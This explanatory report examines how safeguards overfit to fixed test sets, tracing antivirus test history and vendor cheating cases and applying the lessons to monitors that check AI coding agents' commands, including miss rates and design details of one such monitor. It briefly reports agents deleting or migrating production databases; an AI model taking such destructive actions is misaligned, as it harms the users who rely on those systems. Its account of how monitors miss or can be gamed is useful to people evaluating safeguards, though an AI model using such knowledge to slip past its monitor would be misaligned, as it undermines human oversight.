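# Overfitting Safeguards to Fixed Test Sets: From Antivirus Testing to AI Agents

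## How can a safeguard score well on a test and still miss real harm?

A safeguard is any component meant to detect or block harm, such as an antivirus product, a spam filter, or a monitor that checks the actions of an AI agent. An AI agent is a program built on a language model that carries out tasks by itself, often by running commands on a computer. Testers can't know in advance every harm a safeguard will encounter in use, so they plant examples they already know to be harmful and count how many it catches. The count is a good guide to performance in use only if the safeguard would do about as well on harm that nobody planted. It may do much worse on that harm if the safeguard or its builders had already encountered the test examples. Antivirus testers ran into this problem in the 1990s, and builders of monitors for AI agents now face it too.

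An antivirus product inspects the files on a computer and stops the malicious ones. The oldest method is to compare each file with signatures, patterns that identify malicious files the vendor has already analysed. Newer methods check unfamiliar files for suspicious features or monitor what a program does as it runs. For its *Malware Protection Test* (2026), the Austrian laboratory AV-Comparatives tested 20 consumer products on 10,000 malicious files. The testers scanned the files with each product, then ran any the scans had missed to see whether the product would stop them based on their behaviour. They counted a miss if the product neither prevented nor reversed a file's changes to the system.

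Suppose a user asks an AI coding agent to fix a website, and the agent decides that an old database is in the way and issues a command to delete it. Before the command runs, a monitor compares it with the user's request and either allows or blocks it. In *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*, Mallett (2026) reported a real case in which the deletion took nine seconds, and Fortune (2026) described another that followed the removal of safety checks that should have prevented it.

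The AI company Anthropic built a monitor of this kind for its coding agent, Claude Code. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the monitor is itself a language model. It reads the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent cannot talk it into a bad decision. A fast first pass flags anything that looks risky, and a slower second pass reasons about the flagged commands and decides whether to allow them. The company's log of past incidents includes a case in which an agent attempted migrations (changes to a database's structure) on a production database, the live one a business depends on.

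### Seeds, catch rates and false alarms

A seed is a known-harmful example that a tester plants. The seeds together form the test set, which is "fixed" if testers reuse it. The catch rate, which antivirus testers call the detection rate, is the share of seeds that the safeguard catches. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid participants each worked through a coding session where one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The participants refused 143 of these commands, while the monitor blocked 937, a catch rate of 89 percent. Any attentive reader should have refused these commands, so the catch rate is a poor guide to how the monitor performs on ambiguous ones.

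A safeguard's catch rate means little without its number of false alarms, the harmless items it flags or blocks. A product that blocks everything catches every harmful item in a test. In *Insider's Guide to Comparative Anti-Virus Reviews*, the antivirus researcher David Harley recalls a magazine test that gave its "editor's choice" to such a product because it had stopped the whole test set from running, though products of that type cannot tell a threat from a harmless file. AV-Comparatives also tests products on clean files to avoid this problem. In its March 2026 test, products stopped between 99.09 and 99.98 percent of malicious files, while their false alarms ranged from 2 to 54. F-Secure and TotalAV shared the highest protection rate but received a lower award than Kaspersky because each raised 19 false alarms, compared with Kaspersky's 2.

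Builders can usually reduce false alarms by accepting more misses, or the reverse. The first pass of Anthropic's monitor blocked 8.5 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's employees. Adding a second pass cut that to 0.4 percent but raised the share of real dangerous actions that slipped through from 6.6 to 17 percent, in a small sample of 52. The same two-pass monitor missed 5.7 percent of 1,000 artificial attempts to send private data out of a system. Its catch rate was therefore 83 or 94 percent, depending on the test set. Harley made the general point in discussing a 2007 comparison of antivirus scanners, saying that the result described only the 18 samples used, under those test conditions.

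### Four routes to overfitting

Overfitting means fitting the particular examples in a test so closely that the score exceeds performance on new examples of the same kind. An exposed seed is one that the safeguard may already have processed, that may be in its training data, or that its builders may have seen. A fresh seed is new to both the safeguard and its builders at the time of the test. The score gap is the catch rate on exposed seeds minus the catch rate on fresh seeds.

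A test can be fair even if vendors have already seen its files. AV-Comparatives stopped collecting files at the beginning of February 2026 and tested the products in early March with their latest updates, so vendors had about a month to come across the same files. A customer who encounters one of those files in March gets the protection that the test measured. The score becomes misleading when someone treats it as a forecast of protection against malware that no vendor has seen. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) makes the same distinction for AI systems, arguing that prior access spoils a test when it lets the system reach its score through something other than the ability the score is supposed to measure.

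The most direct way for a safeguard to score well is to memorise the test examples. An antivirus product can get a perfect score with one signature per test file. Language models memorise less reliably. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a model whose training data included three copies of every item from six tests. It scored 53.3 percent on average, compared with 42.5 percent for a version trained only on clean data. The gain was about 18 points on one mathematics test and zero on another.

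A more tightly controlled experiment, Singh's *LeakScale* (2026), found smaller effects. Singh wrote 2,048 programming tasks, each with four possible answers and no clues to the right one. Singh then trained two versions of each model, one on the answers to half the tasks and one on the answers to the other half. Seeing the answer raised accuracy by between 3.2 and 10.7 points from a base of about 25 percent, the rate expected from guessing. Most of the gain remained when Singh reworded the tasks, so a tester should not count a reworded seed as fresh.

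Keeping a test secret does not guarantee that its content is new to the model either. Angulo and colleagues point out that a private test written from published case reports may already be familiar to any model trained on those reports. Similarly, a planted attack that closely follows a well-known incident may be familiar to a monitor even if the tester never showed it to anyone.

Builders can also overfit without training the safeguard on any seed, by tuning it or choosing between versions according to the test score. Every score contains some luck, and the version with the best score tends to be one that was lucky on those seeds. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from anonymous models and vote for the better one, before releasing its Llama 4 models. A company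 that can publish its best result and withhold the rest ends up with a ranking that is too high. Choosing by test score can inflate results even when nobody intends it. Anthropic's engineers compared several designs for their monitor on their test set of real dangerous actions and kept the one with the best balance of errors. This is ordinary engineering practice, but a score on that same set may overstate how well the chosen design works.

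A product can also score well by copying other products' verdicts. VirusTotal is a website that runs an uploaded file through many vendors' antivirus scanners and shows all their verdicts. Around the start of 2010, staff at the vendor Kaspersky created 20 harmless programs, made their own product flag ten of them as malicious, and uploaded all 20 to the site. Within ten days, up to 14 other vendors were flagging the ten files too, according to *On the way to better testing*, an article on Kaspersky's research site, Securelist. The article attributes this to the pressure to do well in tests. Testers with hundreds of thousands of files cannot check each one by hand, so they treat a file as malicious if enough scanners flag it. When those scanners are wrong, a product that correctly leaves the file alone appears to have missed malware.

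The experiment probably overstates how much vendors copied each other. ESET, a rival vendor, replied on its blog, WeLiveSecurity (2010), that several vendors had flagged only one or two of the files, and that general rules for spotting suspicious programs might account for some of the detections. In its article, Kaspersky conceded the point about general rules but maintained that copying had clearly influenced some of the results. The two companies then agreed in a joint statement, Securelist's *Cascading false positives*, that false detections passing from vendor to vendor seriously bias comparative tests.

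Lastly, a safeguard can score well by recognising the test. Suppose that every planted deletion command names a server that does not exist. A monitor that learns to block commands naming that server will catch every seed but may still allow the same deletion on a real machine. A harmless example of recognition is the EICAR test file, which antivirus vendors have agreed to flag so that users can check that a scanner is switched on. Harley warns that the file is not a virus and does not belong in a set of virus samples. Angulo and colleagues distinguish recognition from leaked test material, because a system can recognise a test without having any information about the answers. New seeds that carry the same telltale sign are as easy to recognise as the old ones, so the score gap between old and new seeds can be zero while the safeguard fails in use.

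### How much exposed seeds add to a score

A little algebra shows how far exposure can raise a score. Let *m* be the share of seeds that are exposed, and suppose that the safeguard catches all of these. Let *g* be its catch rate on fresh seeds. The exposed seeds contribute *m* to the score. The remaining share, 1 − *m*, contributes only the part that the safeguard catches on its merits, so

score = *m* + (1 − *m*)*g*.

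If every seed had been fresh, the score would have been *g*. The inflation is the difference:

inflation = *m* + (1 − *m*)*g* − *g* = *m*(1 − *g*).

Suppose a test set has 200 seeds, 160 of them exposed, and a safeguard catches every exposed seed but only 60 percent of fresh ones. It catches 160 exposed seeds and 24 of the 40 fresh ones, 184 in total, so it scores 92 percent. The inflation is 0.8 × 0.4, or 32 points above its 60 percent catch rate on fresh seeds. The score gap is larger, at 40 points, because it compares that 60 percent with the 100 percent for exposed seeds, while the overall score combines both groups.

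Exposure helps weak safeguards most, as the same test set shows with three different values of *g*:

| Catch rate on fresh seeds | Score with 160 of 200 seeds exposed | Inflation |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 86% | 56 points |
| 60% | 92% | 32 points |
| 90% | 98% | 8 points |

The best of these safeguards misses one new harm in ten and the worst misses seven in ten, yet their test scores are only 12 points apart, so a buyer could easily think they work about equally well.

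If the tester knows *m*, they can solve the formula for *g*, which equals (score − *m*)/(1 − *m*). Usually nobody outside the vendor knows *m*. A score of 92 percent could then come from a safeguard that catches 92 percent of fresh seeds and had been exposed to none of the test set, or from one that catches no fresh seeds and had been exposed to 92 percent of the test set. Angulo and colleagues illustrate the problem with two students who both score 92 percent on an exam, one by working through the questions and the other by using the answer key.

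These figures are an upper bound because they assume that a safeguard always catches exposed seeds. That assumption is close to true for a scanner that holds a signature for each file, but it may be far off for a safeguard built on a language model. If the catch rate on exposed seeds is *e*, the inflation becomes *m*(*e* − *g*), the exposed share multiplied by the score gap. With the largest gap in Singh's main results, 10.7 points, the safeguard in the example would score about 68.5 percent instead of 92, and the inflation would be 8.5 points. Singh's tasks were multiple-choice programming problems, so this only roughly indicates what a monitor might gain.

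### Overfitting and ageing

A safeguard can also do worse in use than in testing because threats have changed since the test set was assembled. This ageing can happen without any exposure to the test set. Machine-learning researchers call the change in threats concept drift. In *LAMDA*, Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025) trained malware detectors on Android apps from 2013 and 2014, then tested them on other apps from those years and later. The best detector missed 1.7 percent of the malicious apps from 2013 and 2014, about 51 percent of those from 2016 and 2017, and 64 percent of those from 2018 to 2025. None of the test apps were used in training, so overfitting to the test cannot explain the decline.

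The decline is sometimes smaller. *AsmRAG* (2026) followed three malware detectors over about 18 months and found that their F1 scores, which combine misses and false alarms, fell by between 1.7 and 4.3 points. At the other extreme, Adam O'Donnell argued in *Real-world testing of email anti-virus solutions* that spam changes so fast that results from a stored collection of messages become misleading within hours. O'Donnell worked for Cloudmark, which sold rapid-update filters and stood to gain from that view, but the WildList, a monthly list of viruses confirmed to be infecting real users, had a similar weakness. It was always months out of date, as Harley acknowledged.

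A single test at one date cannot separate the two causes. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) notes that a snapshot cannot show drift, however it is divided, because its data have no time axis. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) addressed a similar question about image-recognition programs, which were less accurate on newly collected pictures than on a test set that researchers had reused for years. The later programs' lead over the older ones was larger on the new pictures. If overfitting were the main cause of the drop in accuracy, the later programs should have gained little on the new pictures, because their builders had had more chances to tune to the old ones. The study concluded that most of the drop came from differences between the two sets of pictures.

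A tester can separate overfitting from ageing by running the safeguard on two sets of fresh seeds. One set should match the old test in period and kind of threat, and the other should contain current threats. If the safeguard in the example scores 92 percent on the old test, 60 percent on the matching fresh seeds and 45 percent on the current ones, overfitting accounts for 32 points of the drop and ageing for the other 15.

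Ageing and overfitting need different remedies. An ageing safeguard needs updates that cover current threats, and the test needs current seeds to reveal the decline. To correct for overfitting, the tester has to replace the exposed seeds and keep the new ones away from the safeguard and its builders. Confusing the two problems can make matters worse. A vendor who responds to a poor result by adding the missed seeds to the product's training data will score better on the next run of the same test, but customers may be no safer from other threats.

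## Why did nearly every antivirus product pass tests built on shared samples?

The best-known antivirus tests of the 1990s used viruses from a public list. Most vendors could get the samples weeks or months in advance and add them to their products. Most products therefore detected nearly all of the samples, and buyers could learn little from the scores about which product was better.

### Scanners and stored collections

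The signatures of that period were short runs of bytes copied from known viruses. To make one, someone had to capture the virus, choose a run of bytes that harmless programs did not contain, and send it to customers. Virus Bulletin (1997), a British magazine that also tested products, printed signatures, usually 24 bytes long, for readers to add to their scanners. Its signatures for two versions of the Apparition virus share their first 18 bytes and then differ, so a scanner looking for one full signature would miss the other version.

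Polymorphic viruses scrambled their code differently each time they spread, so scanners that searched for a fixed pattern often missed them. A tester needed many copies of each virus to find out whether a scanner caught it reliably, and not every tester had them. *What is Wild?* (Gordon, 1997) describes a visit to the laboratory of the National Computer Security Association (NCSA, later ICSA), an American company that certified antivirus products. The staff had made fresh copies of only six polymorphic viruses. A rival certifier, the magazine *Secure Computing*, had a thousand copies of each polymorphic virus it had processed so far.

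Magazines and university laboratories ran scanners over stored collections of infected files and counted the detections. More than 10,000 viruses existed by 1997, but most had never spread and were found only in collections, which researchers called zoos. Gordon, who worked at IBM, objected that a zoo score did not show how well a product handled the viruses its users were likely to encounter. A 1992 study by two IBM researchers had shown that a small number of viruses caused most infections. A scanner could miss one of those few and still score well by detecting thousands of viruses that had never spread.

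### How a virus reached the WildList

The antivirus researcher Joe Wells started the WildList in 1993 to find out which viruses were infecting real users. It depended on volunteer reporters, who passed on the viruses that users had sent them. The July issue of The WildList (1997) had 45 reporters and included only incidents for which the reporter had received and identified a sample. Most of the reporters worked in the antivirus industry, and the December issue of The WildList (1996) listed each reporter's employer and product beside their name.

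A virus went onto the main list once two reporters had submitted it. Viruses with one reporter went onto a second list, which the certifiers ignored. The rule kept out flukes and made it harder for a vendor to plant an obscure virus that only its own product could detect. It also kept out viruses that were common in a region with a single reporter. The two reporters were not always independent. A vendor's partners and distributors often had their own reporters, so one infection could reach the list through several people who depended on the same laboratory.

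The organisers checked the samples and shared those on the main list with the industry in a collection named WildCore, but not everyone received it. According to *The wild WildList* (Landesman, 2007), vendors had to take part fully in the exchange of samples to build the library they needed for a good score. Vendors outside the exchange had to find the same viruses on their own.

Testers then built their test sets from the list. Wells (1997) noted in the May issue of *The WildList* that Virus Bulletin and the NCSA were both doing this. The NCSA required a product to detect every virus on the main list, but used a two-month-old version to allow for development time. *Secure Computing* used a three-month-old version for its Checkmark certificate.

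Compiling the list added to these delays. Gordon traced the case of Concept, a virus that spread through Microsoft Word documents. Researchers discovered it in July 1995, and it joined the WildList on 10 September. Under a two-month rule, a certified product did not have to detect it until 10 November, by which time it was spreading rapidly.

Virus Bulletin launched the VB 100% award (later VB100) in January 1998 for products that detected every sample in the magazine's WildList test. The magazine used the most recent list at the date of submission and presented this as a tighter test than its competitors'. It charged vendors almost nothing, while other certifiers charged thousands of dollars a year and attracted suspicion that they set their standards low enough for any paying vendor to pass. The magazine offered no evidence for this suspicion, and it was promoting a rival award. Later rules,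 set out in Virus Bulletin's *VB100 Procedures*, also required products to raise no false alarms on a set of clean files.

A vendor with access to WildCore could see nearly every seed in such a test beforehand. The test could show whether the vendor kept up with a published list, but not how its scanner would do on new viruses.

### Bontchev's critique

The most detailed criticism of the WildList in its first decade came from one of its own reporters, Vesselin Bontchev of FRISK Software, maker of the scanner F-PROT, in *The WildList—Still Useful?* (1999). The list then held two to three hundred of the more than 43,000 known viruses, less than 1 percent. In Virus Bulletin's comparative reviews, most products had about the same detection rate, close to 100 percent. One large vendor had announced that it would concentrate on the listed viruses and treat the rest as secondary.

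Bontchev concluded that testers should use the list only to rule products out. A product that misses a listed virus after its vendor has had months of notice is poor, but one that catches them all is only "worth considering", and buyers need other tests to find out whether it is good. Vendors displayed the certifiers' logos on their boxes and websites, which encouraged buyers to assume that any product that passed was good.

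His company also had evidence that detecting a listed virus did not guarantee detecting its other versions. F-PROT detected the version of the One_Half virus on the WildList. Virus Bulletin, apparently without realising it, tested the product on another version, and F-PROT missed it. One miss doesn't show how often this would happen across products, but a test on the expected files could not have revealed it.

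The selection of viruses was also uneven, because users tended to contact a vendor only when its product failed. Viruses that every scanner handled well therefore rarely reached the reporters. Alan Solomon, who ran a British antivirus company, demonstrated this with Cascade, a virus that seemed to have died out. After he released a version of his product that could no longer remove it, reports of Cascade began to arrive in large numbers.

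Some widespread viruses also produced few usable reports. One, Groov, uploaded a file to FRISK's server each time it copied itself. Bontchev estimated from several hundred thousand uploads that it had infected tens of thousands of machines, but FRISK received only two reports with a sample attached, the only kind the WildList accepted. Groov still made the list, and one of the organisers argued that any widespread virus would eventually be listed. Bontchev replied that a virus with a tenth as many victims might never produce a usable report.

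Certifiers and magazines had already tried to test beyond the WildList. Virus Bulletin added a "standard" set of about 1,500 viruses. ICSA required products to detect everything on the WildList and 90 percent of a further set that it did not disclose. Bontchev asked why this set was secret, how many viruses it contained and how ICSA had chosen them. Secrecy made it harder for vendors to prepare for particular files, but it also kept outsiders from judging whether 90 percent was a demanding threshold.

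Secrecy also did not make the samples new, since every virus in ICSA's set could already have been in the vendors' own collections. Bontchev's preferred remedy, to test on as many known viruses as possible, had the same limitation, because it would not have measured how a product dealt with a virus that no vendor had analysed. It would still have distinguished vendors that had analysed 40,000 viruses from vendors that had analysed 300, which was useful when a customer could be attacked with any of them.

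### The list falls behind

Eight years later the list was still the standard test set, and malware had changed. Andreas Marx and Frank Dessmann worked at AV-Test, a German laboratory that received new malicious files from vendors, companies and decoy computers. Marx and Dessmann (2007), in *The WildList Is Dead, Long Live the WildList!*, compared that supply with every WildList since October 1995. On average the list had gained 13 entries a month, while about 225,000 new malicious files a month were reaching the laboratory by mid-2007. Since the first figure averages almost twelve years, a comparison by period is fairer:

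| Period | New WildList entries per month | New malicious files per month at AV-Test |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 21 | about 10,000 at the end of the year |
| 2006 | 26 | about 100,000 at the end of the year |
| 2007 | 20, up to May | about 225,000 in mid-year |

The list did not grow while the supply of files rose more than twentyfold. Some of that rise was superficial, because malware writers could produce a new file by changing a few bytes of an old one. Most of the gap arose because the list included only programs that copied themselves, and criminals had largely moved to Trojan horses, which pose as something harmless and do not copy themselves. Only one of the ten threats that Microsoft's desktop products then blocked most often could have qualified for the list. Marx and Dessmann acknowledged that the low number of additions also partly reflected a real decline in viruses and worms.

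The number of active reporters had also fallen. During a large outbreak in November 2001, 32 of 69 reporters were active. The May 2007 list named 84 reporters, but only 11 had submitted anything that month. In March and April only nine had. Reporters had to wait for a form and return it quickly, and no colleague could do this for them during a holiday or an illness.

Each list came out about 40 days after the end of the month it covered. A virus that infected someone on 1 May 2007 appeared on a list published around 10 July, 70 days later. Many testers waited longer still, using a three-month-old list, in the words of one report, "to give AV companies time for adding detection of all samples". Some samples were five months old by the time any product was tested on them. Marx and Dessmann blamed the testers for this extra delay and suggested instead giving each product only the updates it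 had at the end of the reporting month.

Old entries also stayed on the list for years. eWeek's June 2008 column *The Anti-Malware Certification Problem* found a worm from 2002 and a Windows 95 virus from 2000 on the latest version. There was some reason to keep them, since Microsoft's figures showed that old email worms were still circulating in great numbers from computers that nobody had cleaned. A scanner that stopped detecting them would have left its users exposed.

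### Who gained from an easy test?

Marx and Dessmann described how incentives could have kept the test easy. Only 10 to 15 percent of the listed reporters appeared to be independent of the vendors. A vendor's reporter might submit only viruses that the vendor's own product could detect, because the vendor could lose a certificate if a troublesome virus got onto the list. They called this "pure speculation". Bontchev had earlier suspected something similar. The ColdApe virus infected hundreds of sites in 1998, including many customers of two large vendors, yet neither vendor's reporters submitted it. Poor communication or neglect would also explain that case.

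The second incentive was the list owner's income from certification. By 2007 the same company owned the WildList and ICSA Labs, which sold certificates. Marx and Dessmann reasoned that an easier test would lead to more certified products and more income. They argued from motive and gave no case in which the owner had made the list easier for that purpose.

People in the industry said openly that the test was easy. Abrams (2007) reported that Myles Jordan of Microsoft told a 2007 workshop in Reykjavik that vendors had clung to the WildList because it was easy. AV-Comparatives' *The “undead” WildList* reported that most of the vendors' technical staff had admitted this, and added that a 100 percent score was good for marketing. AV-Comparatives had an interest of its own, because it sold tests on larger collections.

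John Hawes of Virus Bulletin asked why, if the VB100 test was so easy, some products failed it in every review. eWeek reported that 17 of 37 products failed one VB100 test on Windows Vista, including products from McAfee, Trend Micro and Sophos. iTnews reported in *Latest VB100 malware test brings good news* that all but two products passed another Vista test.

Products with near-perfect detection rates could still fail, because a single miss or false alarm was enough to lose the award. The test that iTnews reported used 100 samples. If a scanner had a 99 percent chance of catching each one, and the misses were independent, it would catch all 100 only about 37 percent of the time. AV-Comparatives pointed to other causes, such as false alarms, very old viruses that were still on the list, and vendors that did not receive WildCore. A failure could also come from one faulty update, so buyers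 who compared passes and failures were often comparing very small differences.

### The case for a minimum standard

Mary Landesman, who wrote about antivirus software for About.com, defended the list in July 2007. She conceded that it excluded most kinds of malware, that it could miss regional outbreaks, and that reporters might over-report viruses their competitors missed. But she argued that it gave every vendor a clear standard to meet, and that this had improved detection across the industry. At the time, criminals were selling fake scanners that frightened people into paying to remove infections they did not have. A certificate based on a widely accepted list let ordinary users tell a real product from a fake one.

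Landesman gave no figures for the improvement in detection. The point about fake scanners is stronger, because it requires only that a worthless product would fail the test. It is also consistent with Bontchev's view that testers should use the list to rule products out. Gordon had taken much the same position in 1997, calling WildList certificates the "bare minimum" but judging the tests a far better measure of protection than zoo tests.

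A shared list also had practical advantages. Commtouch's WildList reporter wrote on the vendor's blog that the list was meant to provide a standard, reproducible test set of relevant samples. Two laboratories could in principle test the same product on the same viruses and compare their results. The organisers examined each sample by hand, so the set contained far less junk, such as damaged or harmless files, than many large collections. Even so, in 1999 the list included three or four viruses for which neither the organisers nor Bontchev could find a working sample. Virus Bulletin refused to test on viruses it could not get to spread, so it had to leave out some on the list.

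As testers moved to larger and newer sets, they had less time to verify each sample. By 2010 most mainstream testers had supplemented or replaced WildList tests with tests that ran malware on a live machine. That year Harley and Lee, who both worked for vendors, summarised the objections to the WildList, including that participants had access to the test set. They also asked whether dropping the list meant that testers no longer considered it practical to validate their samples.

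It is reasonable to defend the test as a minimum standard as long as people take a pass to mean only that a product meets that minimum, and do not also use the test to rank good products.

### What became of WildList testing

The organisers first widened the list to include malware that did not copy itself, formally releasing the Extended WildList in August 2011. Virus Bulletin adopted it for the VB100, and ICSA Labs added it to its certification tests, according to Verizon's *ICSA Labs Enhances Anti-Virus Testing Program to Include 'Extended WildList'*. The wider list dealt with the narrow definition of malware, but vendors and testers still received the samples from the same source.

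Virus Bulletin later stopped requiring a perfect score. Version 1.1 of its *VB100 methodology* allowed a product to miss up to 0.5 percent of the malicious samples (12 to 16 files) and to raise false alarms on up to 0.01 percent of the clean ones. It also introduced a separate Diversity Test on a wider range of recent malware, which did not affect certification. By version 1.2, the *VB100 Methodology* described a certified product as one that met "a minimum standard of quality" and warned readers not to use the test to compare products or to judge their full protection in use. Bontchev had asked for a disclaimer of this kind in 1999.

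The WildList eventually closed. The Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), a body of vendors and testers, replaced it with the ThreatList and asked contributors to send their most common samples and newly discovered threats. The terms of use in AMTSO's *ThreatList License Agreement* date from October 2023. The ThreatList runs on an older AMTSO system that, unlike WildCore, lets testers draw a daily quota of samples and opens wider access only after 24 hours. AMTSO does this so that testers can use files that few vendors have received, although a vendor that contributed a file has still seen it before the test.

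To pass the VB100 now, a product must detect at least 75 percent of the malicious test cases and raise false alarms on no more than 0.05 percent of the clean ones, according to Virus Bulletin's *VB100 for vendors*. In its 2026 test plan, Virus Bulletin (2025) limits the test's purpose to checking whether a product's file scanner can detect common Windows threats without too many false alarms. The drop from 100 to 75 percent does not by itself make the test easier, because the old mark applied to a list of viruses that most vendors already had.

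## Which antivirus vendors were accused of tuning products to tests, and what had they done?

Rivals and testers accused a few vendors of making products that behaved differently in tests than they did for customers, or that gave special treatment to the files a tester used. The main accusations concerned Dr Solomon's in 1997 and two Chinese companies, Qihoo 360 and Tencent, in 2015. The alleged conduct went further than adding every virus on the WildList to a product, which was within the rules because testers had deliberately chosen samples that vendors could get.

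### Dr Solomon's, 1997

The scanner in the AntiVirus Toolkit from Alan Solomon's company switched to heuristic detection once it had found eleven files with different infections. Heuristic detection looks for features typical of viruses, so it can catch some that nobody has analysed. Users could prevent the switch with an undocumented command.

The result for a given virus could therefore depend on what else was on the disk. Suppose a reviewer scans 1,000 viruses, 50 of them unknown to the vendor. The scanner soon makes its eleventh detection, and its heuristics then catch 30 of the unknown viruses, so it scores 98 percent instead of the 95 percent it would have scored without the switch. If a customer's computer had only one of those 30 viruses, the scanner would have stayed in its ordinary mode and missed it. The switch made little difference to viruses the scanner already knew, so it would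 have added little to a score on the WildList.

McAfee, an American competitor, publicised the feature in a press release in early April 1997 and called it a "cheat mode". It said it knew of no customer with that many different infections on one system, and concluded that Dr Solomon's had designed the feature for reviews. It also argued that the switch between modes cast doubt on the product's published scanning speeds. A reviewer who timed the scanner on clean files and measured detection on a virus collection would have combined the speed of one mode with the detection rate of the other.

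Dr Solomon's replied that the scanner was giving heavily infected computers a higher level of detection, and that any user could turn on heuristics at any time. There is some logic to this, because a suspicious file is more likely to be infected if eleven others on the computer already are, so it makes sense to accept a greater risk of false alarms. But this doesn't explain why the company left the command out of the documentation, since a customer troubled by false alarms would have needed it.

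Jakub Kaminski, the technical editor of Virus Bulletin, reviewed the dispute in the May 1997 issue. Kaminski thought the feature was obviously more useful in reviews than in ordinary use, but thought it silly to condemn a method that improved detection. Some antivirus researchers had known about the feature for a while and did not think it mattered much. Kaminski's defence is weaker for customers with a single infected file, who got the improved detection only if they turned on heuristics themselves.

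McAfee had a commercial reason to complain. The columnist George Smith recalled in *Anti-Virus's control fetish* (2002) that Dr Solomon's had regularly detected more viruses than McAfee, and that people in the industry laughed at McAfee's accusation. Smith was attacking McAfee's conduct in general, so his column isn't neutral either.

Vesselin Bontchev later remembered the feature differently. In a comment under Graham Cluley's *Anti-virus product caught cheating by independent testing agency*, he wrote that once the scanner had found more than five different viruses, it stopped identifying each one exactly, which made it faster. He said Solomon was fed up with reviewers who timed the scanner on infected machines. Kaminski's description is probably more reliable, because it dates from the time of the dispute and Bontchev was writing from memory 18 years later. Bontchev also suggested mixing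 clean files in with the viruses and penalising false alarms. A scanner that became more aggressive halfway through would then risk losing points on the clean files.

The June issue of Virus Bulletin reported that the UK Advertising Standards Authority had ruled in favour of Dr Solomon's on a different complaint. It found a McAfee advertisement misleading because the advertisement used old market-share figures and suggested that Solomon had left the company. The ruling did not settle whether the scanner's switch was fair. Kaminski had already predicted that the quarrel would mainly win Dr Solomon's more attention in America.

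### Qihoo 360, 2015

Qihoo reported more than 500 million monthly users of its PC security products at the end of 2014. Its antivirus product contained several detection engines, the components that check whether files are malicious. Qihoo had licensed one from the Romanian vendor Bitdefender and developed another, QVM, itself.

In a joint statement on 30 April 2015, *AV-Comparatives, AV-TEST and Virus Bulletin comment on allegations of inappropriate behavior*, the three laboratories said that every product Qihoo had submitted to them had Bitdefender's engine on and QVM off by default. As far as they could determine, the versions generally available in Qihoo's main markets had Bitdefender's engine off and QVM on. Customers could turn on Bitdefender's engine, but most people never change the settings, which is why most tests use the defaults. Qihoo also told the laboratories that, for the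 tests, it had turned on detection of cracked software and of key generators, which produce licence codes for pirated programs, and had directed the product's online queries to servers closer to the laboratories.

Qihoo had tied for first place with Bitdefender and Kaspersky in AV-Test's latest round on Windows 8.1, according to Tom's Guide's *'Cheating' Chinese Antivirus Firm Blames Cultural Differences*. If the tested version relied on Bitdefender's engine, its score was a poor measure of the protection that most of Qihoo's customers were getting.

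The laboratories said that their test data indicated that the customers' version protected considerably less well and raised more false alarms. AV-Test's *Qihoo 360*, a list of the company's results, shows a less consistent difference in protection. A version labelled as using QVM scored 5.5 out of 6 in December 2014, and a version with both engines scored 6 in August 2015. The difference was much larger in October 2017, when Qihoo's Total Security scored 1 with its default engine and 4 with engines from Avira and Bitdefender.

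AV-Test's *Total Security (Default Engine) 9.2* (2017) gives more detailed results from that later test. The default engine caught 67.3 percent of widespread malware in September and 75.3 percent in October, compared with an industry average of 98.5 percent. The choice of engine can therefore matter a great deal, but these figures come from a different product more than two years later, so they don't show how much Qihoo gained in 2015.

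The case began with an anonymous article published on 20 April 2015 on Baidu Baijia, a platform owned by Qihoo's competitor Baidu. The writer asked how AV-Comparatives could tolerate Qihoo's cheating. *Qihoo 360 says to quit test amid AV-C's cheating accusations* (He Yini, 2015) cites people familiar with the matter as saying that the article prompted the investigation. AV-Comparatives then announced that an unnamed vendor had submitted a product engineered for the major laboratories, and the joint statement followed.

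Some readers of Cluley's blog thought the laboratories should have downloaded the product as a customer would. One reader replied by quoting AV-Comparatives' owner, who had said that the laboratory did download products from vendors' official websites. Downloading was not enough in this case, because the laboratories found the test settings even in versions on what appeared to be public sections of Qihoo's websites. They had to compare those versions with the ones most customers had.

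Qihoo 360 said in its English statement that it had declared the settings when it submitted the product and that the laboratories had confirmed them. It said it had turned Bitdefender's engine off for the public because most users had less powerful computers. The laboratories said Qihoo had confirmed the difference between the engines only after several requests. An outsider cannot settle the dispute without the correspondence. Either way, buyers reading the published scores would have assumed that the tested settings were the default ones.

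AV-Test's performance scores give some support to Qihoo's point about slower computers. The version labelled QVM scored 5 out of 6 in December 2014, and the version with both engines scored 4 in August 2015. But in 2017, Total Security scored 5.5 with either set of engines. Even if the extra engine slowed computers down, that would only have been a reason for Qihoo to leave it off in the tests as well.

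Qihoo also defended itself on Facebook, Tom's Guide reported, saying that AV-Comparatives classed some legitimate and popular Chinese add-ons as malware, and that all Chinese vendors modified their products for foreign laboratories. A real disagreement over what counts as malware could justify adjusting the product to flag those add-ons, but not replacing the engine that handled every other file.

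Qihoo also accused Baidu and Tencent of submitting altered products. The laboratories found flags in both companies' code that were named after test laboratories, which suggested that the products might behave differently in those laboratories. They found similar flags in Qihoo's own products. They found no evidence that the flags gave Baidu or Tencent a significant advantage, and in some cases the flags seemed to put the product at a disadvantage. Baidu and Tencent gave reasons for the flags, which the laboratories accepted but did not include in their statement.

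The laboratories revoked all the certifications and rankings they had given Qihoo that year. Reports differ on which tests Qihoo then left. He Yini wrote that it was leaving AV-Comparatives' tests because it considered their standards out of date, while South China Morning Post's *Qihoo cuts ties with three antivirus testing firms in software dispute* reported that it was leaving all three laboratories. If Qihoo did leave AV-Test, it had returned by August 2015, when AV-Test published a new result for its product. AV-Test listed the two engines in the product's name, so readers could see what it had tested.

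### Tencent, 2015

Tencent was accused of tuning its product to performance tests, which measure how much a security product slows a computer down. An antivirus product that checks programs as they run can save time by skipping some. AV-Test found that Tencent's product skipped all the programs in the lab's performance test.

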